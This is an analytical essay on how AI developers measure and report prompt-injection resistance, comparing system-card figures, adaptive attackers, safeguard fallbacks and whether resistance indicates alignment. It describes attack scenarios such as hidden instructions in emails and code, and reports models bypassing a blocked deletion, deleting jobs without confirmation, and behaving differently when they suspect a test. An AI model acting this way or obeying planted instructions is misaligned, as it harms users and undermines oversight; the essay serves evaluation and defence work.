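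Some of this improvement is certainly real. On an outside benchmark from Gray Swan, the attack success rate within 15 attempts also fell, from 27.0% to 8.5%. It's harder to judge how much of the 18-fold reduction would carry over to an unfamiliar attacker, because OpenAI continued to use the GPT-Red approach in Astra's training and then tested Astra with GPT-Red's automated evaluations. For the card's static tests of jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get harmful help from the model, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. It describes no such split for its internal injection tests. Including one would be an easy way to make the 99.79% figure more convincing.

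OpenAI states that it tested the model for jailbreaks without the protections used in production, and that the version of Astra tested on the Gray Swan benchmark had safeguards enabled. It doesn't specify whether safeguards were enabled for the internal injection tests, so readers can't tell from the card whether the 99.79% result describes Astra alone or Astra with filters.

With the Astra card, OpenAI retired both of its older tests on the grounds that recent models had saturated them. Connectors was overdue for retirement, but the case is weaker for Search and Function-Calling, where Sol's last published score was 0.910. In the GPT-Red post, OpenAI had described some of its other injection benchmarks as saturated at above 97%. Astra may have reached that level, but OpenAI doesn't give its score, so the only series that readers could follow from GPT-5.1 onwards ends before Astra. OpenAI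 already describes the new direct test as saturated, at 99.99%. The indirect test will soon be saturated as well unless GPT-Red also improves.

Astra's scores don't apply to the whole GPT-6 family. On 7 October, OpenAI published results for two other GPT-6 models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same indirect test as in September, indirect attacks succeeded almost 14 times as often on GPT-6 Sol as on Astra, and GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of 2.87% was only slightly better than that of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model of the previous generation. Astra and GPT-6 Sol both scored 99.99% against direct attacks, so a customer who compared only those scores would miss the difference on indirect attacks, which matters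 most for an agent reading email.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covers new versions of Astra and Sol. On his blog thezvi, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes highlights from its safety overview, including a regression in resistance to jailbreaks that led OpenAI to adjust when both models refuse high-risk requests. None of the quoted highlights concerns prompt injection. The September rate of 99.79% is for GPT-6 Astra, and the 6.2 version may not match it, particularly since a related kind of robustness got worse.

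### Confirmations and planted messages in the alignment chapter

Some of the Astra card's most informative results for someone with an email agent are in its alignment chapter rather than its injection section. OpenAI describes tests there in realistic workplace applications, including messaging, email and sales software. The instructions are ambiguous, the files are easy to confuse and the permissions are complicated, but each task can be completed safely. The failures OpenAI counts in these tests are mostly like case B, since the difficulty comes from the task rather than from an attacker's instructions.

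Operator's confirmations have since become a confirmation policy, which OpenAI trains its models to follow and supplies to the agent as instructions. These tests also compared results with and without the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome in 18.8% of cases without it and 8.0% with it. For Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. The policy therefore helped the older model much more than the newer one, which rarely caused such outcomes even without it. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data exfiltration (data going somewhere it shouldn't), which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

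These figures come from tests without an attacker, so they don't measure how often a confirmation would stop a hijacked agent. The model receives the policy as text in the same sequence of tokens as the attacker's email, so a successful injection might override the policy too.

Another test in the alignment chapter does contain planted instructions. OpenAI developed it after its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. An agent has a browsing task but no internet connection. It can reach a simulated message board, where posts encourage actions such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

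This is prompt injection by the usual definition, but OpenAI classifies it under alignment because the company wants to know whether agents seek each other out and act beyond their assigned tasks. Both classifications are reasonable, since a model could fail because it trusts what it reads too readily, because it is too inclined to seek help with its task, or both.

GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded against Sol only 3.77% of the time, but the same model followed instructions on a message board 52% of the time. OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to elicit this behaviour, so 52% isn't a typical rate. Still, the result shows that resisting one very strong attacker doesn't guarantee that a model will resist a quite different attack, even a few posts it could simply ignore.

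### Google

Google's most detailed account of prompt injection is in a research paper rather than a model card. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi et al., 2025) describes tests of Gemini against several automated attackers that adapt to its responses. In the main scenario, an agent has access to a user's private information, such as a passport number, and an attacker uses an email to try to make the agent send it to them. Defences that worked against fixed attacks often did much worse against adaptive ones. The researchers also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, much as OpenAI later did with GPT-Red.

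When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said the model was more resistant to prompt injection, but the launch post gave no attack success rate. Google also publishes reports under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks from advanced models. These reports cover dangers such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, so a prompt injection that hijacks a user's inbox fits poorly within their scope, as it does under California's law.

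Trade press reported in mid-2026 that Google had moved prompt injection out of its model card. Those reports came before Gemini 4, so they aren't evidence about what Google publishes for that model.

A separate paper on prompt injection can be as transparent as a system card, because it has room to explain the attacks and the failed defences, and the 2025 paper does this well. But papers don't appear with every release. A company deciding whether to give a new Gemini model access to its email needs the attack success rate for that model, and can't get it from results for Gemini 2.5.

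### Meta and xAI

The same trade press coverage reported that Meta, the developer of Muse Spark, gave no injection figures. Meta has, however, published figures for a safeguard. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), by Sahana Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, describes an open-source set of protections that developers can put around an agent. One component scans incoming text for attacks. Another, called AlignmentCheck, checks the agent's reasoning for signs that it has stopped pursuing the user's goal. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark, the two together reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, though the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks.

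The name AlignmentCheck uses "alignment" in the broad sense. LlamaFirewall's results are for a protection that works with many models, and they don't show how Muse Spark would do without it.

Meta has also proposed a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it reads untrusted material, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things and communicate with the outside world. The agent in the inbox example has all three, so under this rule it needs supervision. Meta assumes, much as David C does, that models will remain vulnerable for now. A developer with that view may see less point in publishing a rate for each model, but a customer could still use such a rate to decide how closely to supervise the agent.

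xAI took a simpler approach in its model card for Grok 4 in August 2025. It ran AgentDojo, which simulates tools such as email, banking and workplace chat and places attacks in the data that those tools return, and it reported an attack success rate of about 2%. Using a public benchmark lets outsiders repeat the test, which they can't do with Anthropic's private browser environments or with GPT-Red. But a developer can also train on a public benchmark. Grok 4 is now an old model, so its 2% is no guide to the current one.

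In that card, xAI put hijacking under "abuse potential", together with harmful requests from users, and put deception under a separate heading, "concerning propensities". The card therefore presents hijacking as something people do to the model, separate from the model's own tendencies. OpenAI's Operator card, published seven months earlier, opens with a scheme that makes a similar distinction, attributing prompt injection to a hostile website rather than to the model.

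### The reporting formats compared

The table shows the main formats, with Anthropic's for comparison. The entries for Google, Meta and xAI describe publications from 2025, not their current models.

| Developer and test | Surfaces tested | Kind of attacker | Better score | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July and September 2026 cards | Coding, computer use, browser | Adaptive program or prepared attacks, depending on the surface | Lower | Rates with and without |
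| OpenAI, Operator | Browser | Static | Lower | Monitor tested separately |
| OpenAI, Connectors and Search and Function-Calling | Connected apps, search, function calls | Static | Higher | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-Red on GPT-5.6 | Chat, agents using tools | Adaptive model | Lower | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-Red on GPT-6 Astra | Chat, agents using tools | Adaptive model | Higher | Not stated |
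| Google, Gemini paper | Agent reading email | Adaptive programs | Lower | Rates with and without |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | Simulated apps in AgentDojo | Static | Lower | Rates with and without |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Simulated apps in AgentDojo | Static | Lower | One rate only |

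## How much do the numbers depend on the test?

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of injection attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in coding environments. In September, it reported 2.68% for the same model and attacker, and 90.93% for a stronger attacker. All three rates are with thinking on and without the input probes. Anthropic mentions no change to Opus 5 in either system card, so the differences almost certainly come from the tests.

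In a coding attack, someone might hide an instruction in a comment or configuration file, telling the agent to add a backdoor while it fixes a bug. Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, or 8,000 in total. Gray Swan trained the original version of Shade on these scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success.

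| Model, with thinking and no probes | July, original Shade | September, original Shade | September, stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) |
| Fable 5 (in July, as Mythos 5) | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) |

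### Why the rate rose with the same attacker

In September, Anthropic ran its injection tests for the first time with the classifiers that block risky cybersecurity and biology requests. When a classifier blocked a coding request to Opus 5, Opus 4.8 could answer instead, and it answered 57% of the requests that got a valid response. In July, attacks on Opus 4.8 had succeeded 7.03% of the time. At the two models' July rates, a mixture of 57% Opus 4.8 and 43% Opus 5 would give a success rate of about 4.2%. The fallback is more than enough to explain the rise in the success rate to 2.68%.

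Sonnet 5 is a useful check on this explanation because none of its requests went to another model. Its rate hardly moved between July and September. If Gray Swan had improved the attacker or made the scenarios harder, Sonnet 5's rate would probably have risen too. But Opus 4.8 answered 99% of Fable 5's requests, so the 9.70% in Fable 5's row of the table is really a result for Opus 4.8.

### Why the stronger attacker did so much better

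The fallback alone can't explain the 90.93%, because Anthropic says some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic doesn't give the share of requests that fell back in this test. If it was 57% again and every attack on the fallback model worked, nearly four-fifths of the attacks that reached Opus 5 must also have succeeded.

Gray Swan trained the stronger Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Like the original, it was trained on the 40 scenarios that Anthropic then used for the test. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model and treats the results as a stress test rather than a forecast of real attacks. That seems right for the absolute success rate, but attackers can practise against coding agents more easily than against most targets. They can download a public project, subscribe to the same product and test their attacks in private.

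The stronger attacker also changed the models' ranking. The original Shade succeeded less often against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1, but the stronger version succeeded much more often against Opus 5. Anthropic plans to use the stronger version as its main coding benchmark. Future cards may therefore report attack success rates in coding far above the 0.56% reported in July 2026, even for models that are more resistant than Opus 5.

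### When a safeguard makes hijacking easier

In the stronger test, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted the attack in every one. Its fallback model, Opus 4.8, handled about 64% of the requests. Attacks on the two models as a combined system succeeded on 56.87% of attempts, and every success came from a response by Opus 4.8. This implies that attacks succeeded on roughly 89% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered.

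The classifier responsible is meant to stop users from getting help with cyberattacks, which is misuse (case C). An injection in a code repository is often a hacking attempt, so it may trigger the classifier, which then moves the task from a model that would probably have ignored the injection to one that usually follows it. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The 2,826 refusals are good evidence about Fable 5.1, but they don't show that it would resist every attack in the test. The classifier diverted some requests before the model saw them, and those may have contained the most effective attacks. The requests also came from at most 40 scenarios, so many must have been close variations on each other. With the original Shade, Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and again no attack succeeded.

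For someone using a coding agent, the relevant attack success rate is the one for the whole system, which depends on what other protections are running alongside the model. With the input probes on, the stronger Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% to 12.80%. This was the lowest rate with probes for any model in the test, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate without probes, but the probes helped it much less, reducing its rate from 19.47% to 15.76%.

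Many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, have more protection than this because auto mode is now the default. But the September card gives no coding rate with auto mode on, which is the number that would matter most to an ordinary Claude Code user. That rate is presumably below 12.80%.

These results are also specific to Fable 5.1. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 in early testing, which should mean fewer fallbacks. But that testing covered use of Anthropic's products, and a set of attacks could trigger the classifier much more often than that use did.

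### A mislabelled setting

The September card also corrects an error in earlier results. Anthropic had changed its programming interface so that its latest models think unless the customer turns thinking off. Gray Swan had left the setting blank in its runs "without thinking", so the Claude 5 models used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason. Gray Swan found the mistake, and Anthropic published corrected results.

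The correction makes the biggest difference for Opus 5 in computer use. The July card reported an attack success rate of 0.39% without thinking, slightly lower than the rate with thinking. The corrected rate is 3.57%, with successful attacks in four of the 14 scenarios instead of one. The rate with thinking fell over the same period, so a harder test probably doesn't explain the increase. A developer who read the July card and turned thinking off to save money would have unknowingly made the agent much easier to hijack.

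Thinking doesn't always help, as the July results for Opus 4.8 had already shown. Against the stronger coding attacker, Sonnet 5's rate was lower with thinking (19.47%) than without (40.30%), but Opus 5's was higher with thinking (90.93%) than without (84.94%).

### The Gray Swan benchmark

An outside benchmark should make it easier to compare developers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI report scores on one from Gray Swan. The benchmark grew out of a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Anthropic proposed the competition and was one of Gray Swan's partners, which also included OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

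In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a fake marketing email that tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

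The rule about hiding the attack had a large effect on the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only around half of those also met the rule's conditions for the reply, so its official attack success rate was 8.5%, the highest of the 13 models. Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Gray Swan had asked the companies to switch off any filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use, partly because participants spread their efforts unevenly across models and scenarios.

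Unlike the competition, the benchmark in the system cards is a static test. Gray Swan takes attacks that succeeded in the competition and replays them against newer models, so the results depend heavily on which attacks it chooses. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks across models, the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made only from attacks on weak models would therefore give strong models nearly perfect scores. For the version in the cards, Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, which should reduce this problem.

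The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Anthropic's July card used 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and about 1,800 attacks. The September scores for the two OpenAI models come from OpenAI, and the July score for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's description of Anthropic's chart.

| Model | July version | September version |
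|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not yet released | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | no score | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

All three models tested on both versions of the benchmark did worse on the larger one, and the attack success rate for Opus 5 more than doubled. The new attacks and scenarios are a more likely cause than fallbacks, which Anthropic had also started enabling. Fallbacks probably had little effect, because attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about equally often whether Opus 4.8 (0.06%) or Fable 5.1 (0.07%) answered.

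The fallback made little difference here, although it was decisive in the coding test. One possible reason is that Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Claude models, so its attacks may have suited Opus 4.8 particularly well, whereas the benchmark's attacks came from people trying to hijack many companies' models.

In July, Anthropic wrote that attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. On the larger version of the test, they were less than six times as likely. Opus 5 was still clearly more resistant, but the multiple depended on which attacks Gray Swan had included. Sol's 20.0% attack success rate also shows that its perfect score on OpenAI's Connectors test was little evidence that it could resist other attacks.

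The benchmark results don't all come from the same test conditions. Anthropic's models ran without the injection probes, though in September they had the standard classifiers. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protections. OpenAI says the version of Astra that produced the 8.5% result had safeguards enabled. If the differences in safeguards favoured anyone, they probably favoured Anthropic's competitors, so they don't explain Anthropic's lead.

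A different inequality could favour Anthropic. Models targeted in a competition tend to do worse on the benchmark built from it, because contestants tailored their attacks to those models. In July, Anthropic noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score wasn't directly comparable for this reason. In September, it reported results only for models that hadn't been targets. Gray Swan also gives partner companies the attacks on their own models, so a partner can train later models against those attacks.

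Gray Swan now publishes scores itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates of successful prompt injection, at 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. These figures aren't comparable with Fable 5.1's 1.0% from September, because Gray Swan updates its attacks as it runs new competitions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* says the company keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan also funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

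### What fifteen attempts can reveal

Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol on the July benchmark succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − (1 − 0.031)^15, or about 38%. The reported figure was 20.0%, a little over half that.

The likely explanation is that Sol's weaknesses were concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose that each attempt had a 14.5% chance of success in six of the 28 scenarios and no chance in the other 22. The average success rate for a single attempt would still be 3.1%. But an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 90% of the time in each of the six weak scenarios, which works out to about 19% of all scenarios, close to the real result.

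Real weaknesses won't divide so neatly, but a company might still read 20% as a moderate risk for all of its agents, when a few kinds of task are very risky and most are fairly safe. Separate results for each surface help prevent this mistake. For Fable 5.1, the September rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. A company that uses the model only through tools has much less to worry about than one that lets it operate a desktop.

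Clustering can only lower the rate for repeated attempts, so assuming independent attempts gives a rough upper limit. In OpenAI's own test of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red succeeded on 0.21% of its queries, which would give a success rate of at most about 3.1% within 15 attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate was 8.5%. The two tests use different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other. But fixed attacks from an outside source seem to have been harder for Astra to resist than new attacks from GPT-Red, whose approach OpenAI had used in Astra's training.

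### What a zero can rule out

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of similar scenarios, and attackers could succeed in a share q of all such scenarios, the probability of finding no vulnerable scenario among the 129 would be (1 − q)^129. This falls to 5% when q is about 2.3%, so a reader could be 95% confident that q is below about 2.3%. The same calculation gives a bound of about 2.7% for September's 110 scenarios, where no attack succeeded either.

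The bound is based on the 129 scenarios rather than the 1,290 attempts because ten attempts at one webpage are not ten separate pieces of evidence. If the classifier detects one attempt to send a file to a stranger, it will probably detect all ten. Counting every attempt would make the bound ten times lower, but repeating a scenario provides little evidence about scenarios that nobody tested.

The true rate could also be zero, since 2.3% is an upper bound. The bound applies only to attacks like those in Anthropic's 129 scenarios, which an agent encounters in a screenshot or the text of a page. Testing any number of poisoned webpages would not have revealed Opus 5.5's weakness to instructions in pasted text, for example.

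### Attacks that the defender hasn't seen

Anthropic warns in both cards that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Its source is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including special prompts, additional training and filters that detect attacks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

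Nasr and colleagues then tailored attacks to each defence. Their automated methods generated an attack, measured how well it worked and used the result to improve the next one. Some used gradients, which show how small changes to the text would affect the model's output, while others used reinforcement learning or search. Human red-teamers also attacked some of the defences. Against most of the 12 defences, the success rate rose above 90%.

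These were mostly research defences, so the paper doesn't prove that a current commercial product would fail in the same way. It does show that a defence with an attack success rate near zero against old attacks can have a rate above 90% against new ones. Fable 5.1's system card has a recent example. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts at a coding task succeeded 0.3% of the time. Shade, a stronger attacker, succeeded on 56.87% of single attempts in its own coding scenarios. Both results include the fallback to Opus 4.8.

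An attacker described as adaptive may not have adapted to the model being tested. Gray Swan had trained the original Shade against earlier Claude models, so the July coding result for Opus 5, like the September browser result for Fable 5.1, showed only how well attacks on older models transferred to newer ones.

A large number of attacks doesn't guarantee variety either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They attacked a small model with two automated tools, one of which found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. They then retrained the model separately on each set and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both retrained models. In the worst case, the model trained on the larger set fell for an attack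 in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model.

The researchers think that the tools kept reusing tricks that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. The tools checked for variety only in wording, so an old attack could count as new if some capital letters changed. The experiment was small, and its 40 tasks were ones where simple attacks had already worked on the original model, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. Attacks were also reused in Gray Swan's competition, where one template, which tells the model that it is inside a simulation, accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

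The same researchers built a defence called PIPETTE, which rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks on two small models trained this way succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, so a developer could truthfully publish either number.

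## Does resistance to prompt injection show that a model is aligned?

Resistance to prompt injection is part of alignment in the broad sense, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions isn't doing what its user wants. It is only weak evidence of alignment in the narrow sense, which concerns the aims a model pursues when nobody is attacking it. Resistance and narrow alignment often improve together from one model to the next, but there are clear exceptions. Some of the models hardest to hijack have also done things nobody asked for.

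### The case for counting it as alignment

An agent can't serve its user without knowing who its user is. Safety researchers call the parties whose instructions an agent should act on its "principals". In the inbox example, these are the developer who wrote the standing instructions and the user who asked for a summary. The sender of an email isn't a principal, whatever the email contains. In case A, the agent treated a stranger's sentence as if it were the user's request, so it failed at a basic part of serving the user, which is working out what the user has asked for.

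Both Anthropic and OpenAI ask their models to make this distinction. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email and not as orders. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise gives text from tools, files and webpages no authority by default. A model that obeys a planted instruction therefore departs from its developer's own definition of good conduct.

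OpenAI also connects prompt-injection resistance with alignment in its training. In describing how it aligned GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists recognising and resisting prompt injection among the skills it teaches, along with common sense in agentic work and good responses to signs of mental health problems. It hopes that teaching these skills will produce judgment that carries over to new situations. Sahana Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta made the same connection when they named AlignmentCheck.

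The best argument for this view is that the same skill may prevent both case A and case B. Anthropic describes an early version of Opus 5 that tried to delete rows from a production database and, when a policy blocked it, used a workaround instead of handing the job back to the user. Just before the model acted, a tool that translates its internal activity into short descriptions produced text suggesting that it believed the user had already approved, although the user had approved nothing. In another test, Opus 5 received a reminder that any deletion needed the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. It reasoned that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was sufficient, and deleted 120 jobs.

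Neither example involved an attacker, so both resemble case B. But the mistake is close to the one in case A, because the agent acted on permission it didn't have. A model that got better at tracking who had authorised what might improve in both cases.

There is also the practical argument that a user whose emails are gone has lost the same thing in case A as in case B. A developer that makes hijacking rarer has therefore made its agent better aligned, in the broad sense of the word.

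### The case against

A model could reject every injected instruction and still pursue goals of its own. Suppose the agent in case B had the goal of emptying inboxes. It would ignore a hidden instruction to forward the emails, because forwarding them would interfere with that goal. It would then pass the injection test and still delete every email. If anything, an agent with strong goals of its own has an extra reason to resist hijacking, since a hijacker would divert it from them.

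A good prompt-injection score is evidence of alignment only to the extent that misaligned models are less likely than aligned ones to achieve it. Suppose that half of all models were misaligned, and that 99% of the aligned models and 95% of the misaligned ones passed a test. A pass would raise the probability that a model was aligned from 50% to only 51%. If 50% of the misaligned models passed instead, the probability would rise to 66%. The real pass rates are unknown. But injection training rewards a model for resisting attacks regardless of its other goals, so there is no obvious reason why a misaligned model should do much worse.

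A well-known definition of alignment supports this side. In a 2018 essay, the researcher Paul Christiano called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, and treated competence as a separate matter. An agent that mistakes a stranger's line for its user's request may still be trying to help its user. If so, by Christiano's definition, its mistake is one of competence, and training can correct it without changing what the agent is trying to do. David C's description of language models as "inherently confusable" also fits this reading of case A, since a confused model needn't have bad aims.

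The argument from equal harm is weaker than it looks, because cases A and B lead to different predictions. Keeping attackers out of the inbox would make an agent safe there if it deletes emails only when an attacker tells it to, but not if it deletes them on its own initiative.

Gains from outside classifiers are not evidence about whether the model itself is aligned. Auto mode cut the success rate of browser attacks on Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero without changing the model. Safeguards can also make a product look less aligned. Opus 5 does slightly worse on some of Anthropic's alignment measures when its classifiers are on, because they pass some requests to Opus 4.8, which is more likely to help with harmful ones. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing harm.

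An agent that obeyed only its user would protect the inbox in case A, but in case C it would delete the emails documenting the complaint. Even resistance to misuse isn't a single trait, as refusal rates for two models show. Sonnet 5, the model that best resisted browser attacks in July, refused 84.68% of harmful computer-use requests, compared with 93.75% for Opus 5. In Claude Code, however, Sonnet 5 refused more harmful requests than Opus 5 (92.37% versus 89.00%).

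Supporters of the broad view can reply that an aligned agent serves only its principals' *legitimate* intentions, so refusing in case C is part of alignment too. This is fair, but it makes injection resistance one of several components of alignment, and a good score on it doesn't show that a model has the others.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether computer-using agents notice harm that builds up through steps that each look reasonable. When Claude Code ran on Qwen3-Coder, a model with downloadable weights, 73.63% of the attacks succeeded. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that aligning the model isn't enough to make an agent safe. That conclusion assumes Qwen3-Coder is reasonably well aligned, but the high failure rate could also be evidence that it isn't.

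### How Anthropic audits behaviour

Whether resistance to prompt injection and alignment go together in practice is partly an empirical question, and Anthropic's cards have the most material on it. Their broadest measure of alignment is an automated behavioural audit. Anthropic starts with a list of scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, which had about 1,600 entries in July 2026 and about 2,100 in September. The scenarios include attempts at misuse, routine tasks and opportunities to undermine Anthropic's safety work.

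For each scenario, an AI investigator probes the model under test. The investigator can write the developer's standing instructions, play the user, and invent tools and their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. In some sessions, the tested model works on a real, isolated computer. For instance, an investigator might set up the model as an email agent, ask it for a summary and see whether it deletes anything.

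A separate judge model then reads the transcript and scores it out of 10 on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic averages the scores over about 3,200 sessions per model in the July card and 4,100 in the September card. Mythos 5 was the judge for both cards, and in July Opus 5 still scored better than Mythos 5 did.

The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. This keeps most averages low, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

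None of the audit dimensions that Anthropic lists in either card covers injected instructions, but some are related. One measures whether the model accepts claims of authority it can't verify, like the claim in the fake employer's email. Another covers cooperation with a prompt, supposedly from a second AI, that asks for help tampering with safeguards. Anthropic also uses the word "injected" for sessions in which the investigator writes harmful replies in the model's own voice and checks whether the model continues, but this is very different from hiding an instruction in an email.

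An investigator could plant an instruction in a made-up tool result, and the judge could then mark the model down for misaligned behaviour in general. But a few such sessions would barely affect the average. A model that scored 10 in 2% of sessions and 1 in the rest would average 1.18. Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots of the audit, such as very long sessions and conversations in languages other than English. Injection isn't among them, though Anthropic doesn't present the list as complete.

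The audit and the injection tests therefore measure mostly different things, so if both rank the same model higher, it isn't merely because they count the same failures.

A model that recognises the audit as a test may behave differently in it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found strong signs of this in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. A transcript counted if the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the audit inflates scores most for the models that suspect it most.

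### Where the two measures agree and disagree

The table compares pairs of models on both kinds of measure. The injection columns give attack success rates, with the first model's rate first. Anthropic presents the audit scores as charts, so the last column shows only which model did better. The first four rows use the July tests and the rest use the September tests, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

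| Models compared | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Browser attempts, no safeguards | Alignment results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.0% and 5.5% | 3.70% and 31.5% | Opus 5 better on the audit |
| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 2.0% and 5.9% | 3.70% and 0.93% | Opus 5 better on the audit |
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.0% and 2.6% | 3.70% and 29.7% | Opus 5 better on the audit |
| Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.6% and 5.5% | 29.7% and 31.5% | About level in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 much worse in a UK sabotage test |
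| Fable/Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | 1.0% and 4.8% | 2.64% and 2.09% | Mythos 5.1 slightly worse on the audit |
| Fable/Mythos 5.1 and Fable/Mythos 5 | 1.0% and 6.5% | 2.64% and 6.04% | Mythos 5.1 better on the audit |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5% and 27.0% | no result | Astra better on OpenAI's alignment tests |

The measures agree most clearly when a new model replaces an older one of the same class. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on both measures. The 5.1 models also did better on both than their predecessors, and Astra did better than Sol. But a developer whose training was improving in general would produce this pattern even if prompt-injection resistance and alignment were unrelated.

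Whether injection resistance and audit results rank two models the same way can depend on the injection test. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model in the browser test, but Opus 5 did better on the audit. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 was also harder to hijack than Sonnet 5, which matches the audit. But the benchmark and the audit conflict for another pair. Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate of any model in the September card, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Someone could therefore argue either that resistance and alignment go together or that they don't, by choosing the injection test that suits each pair of models.

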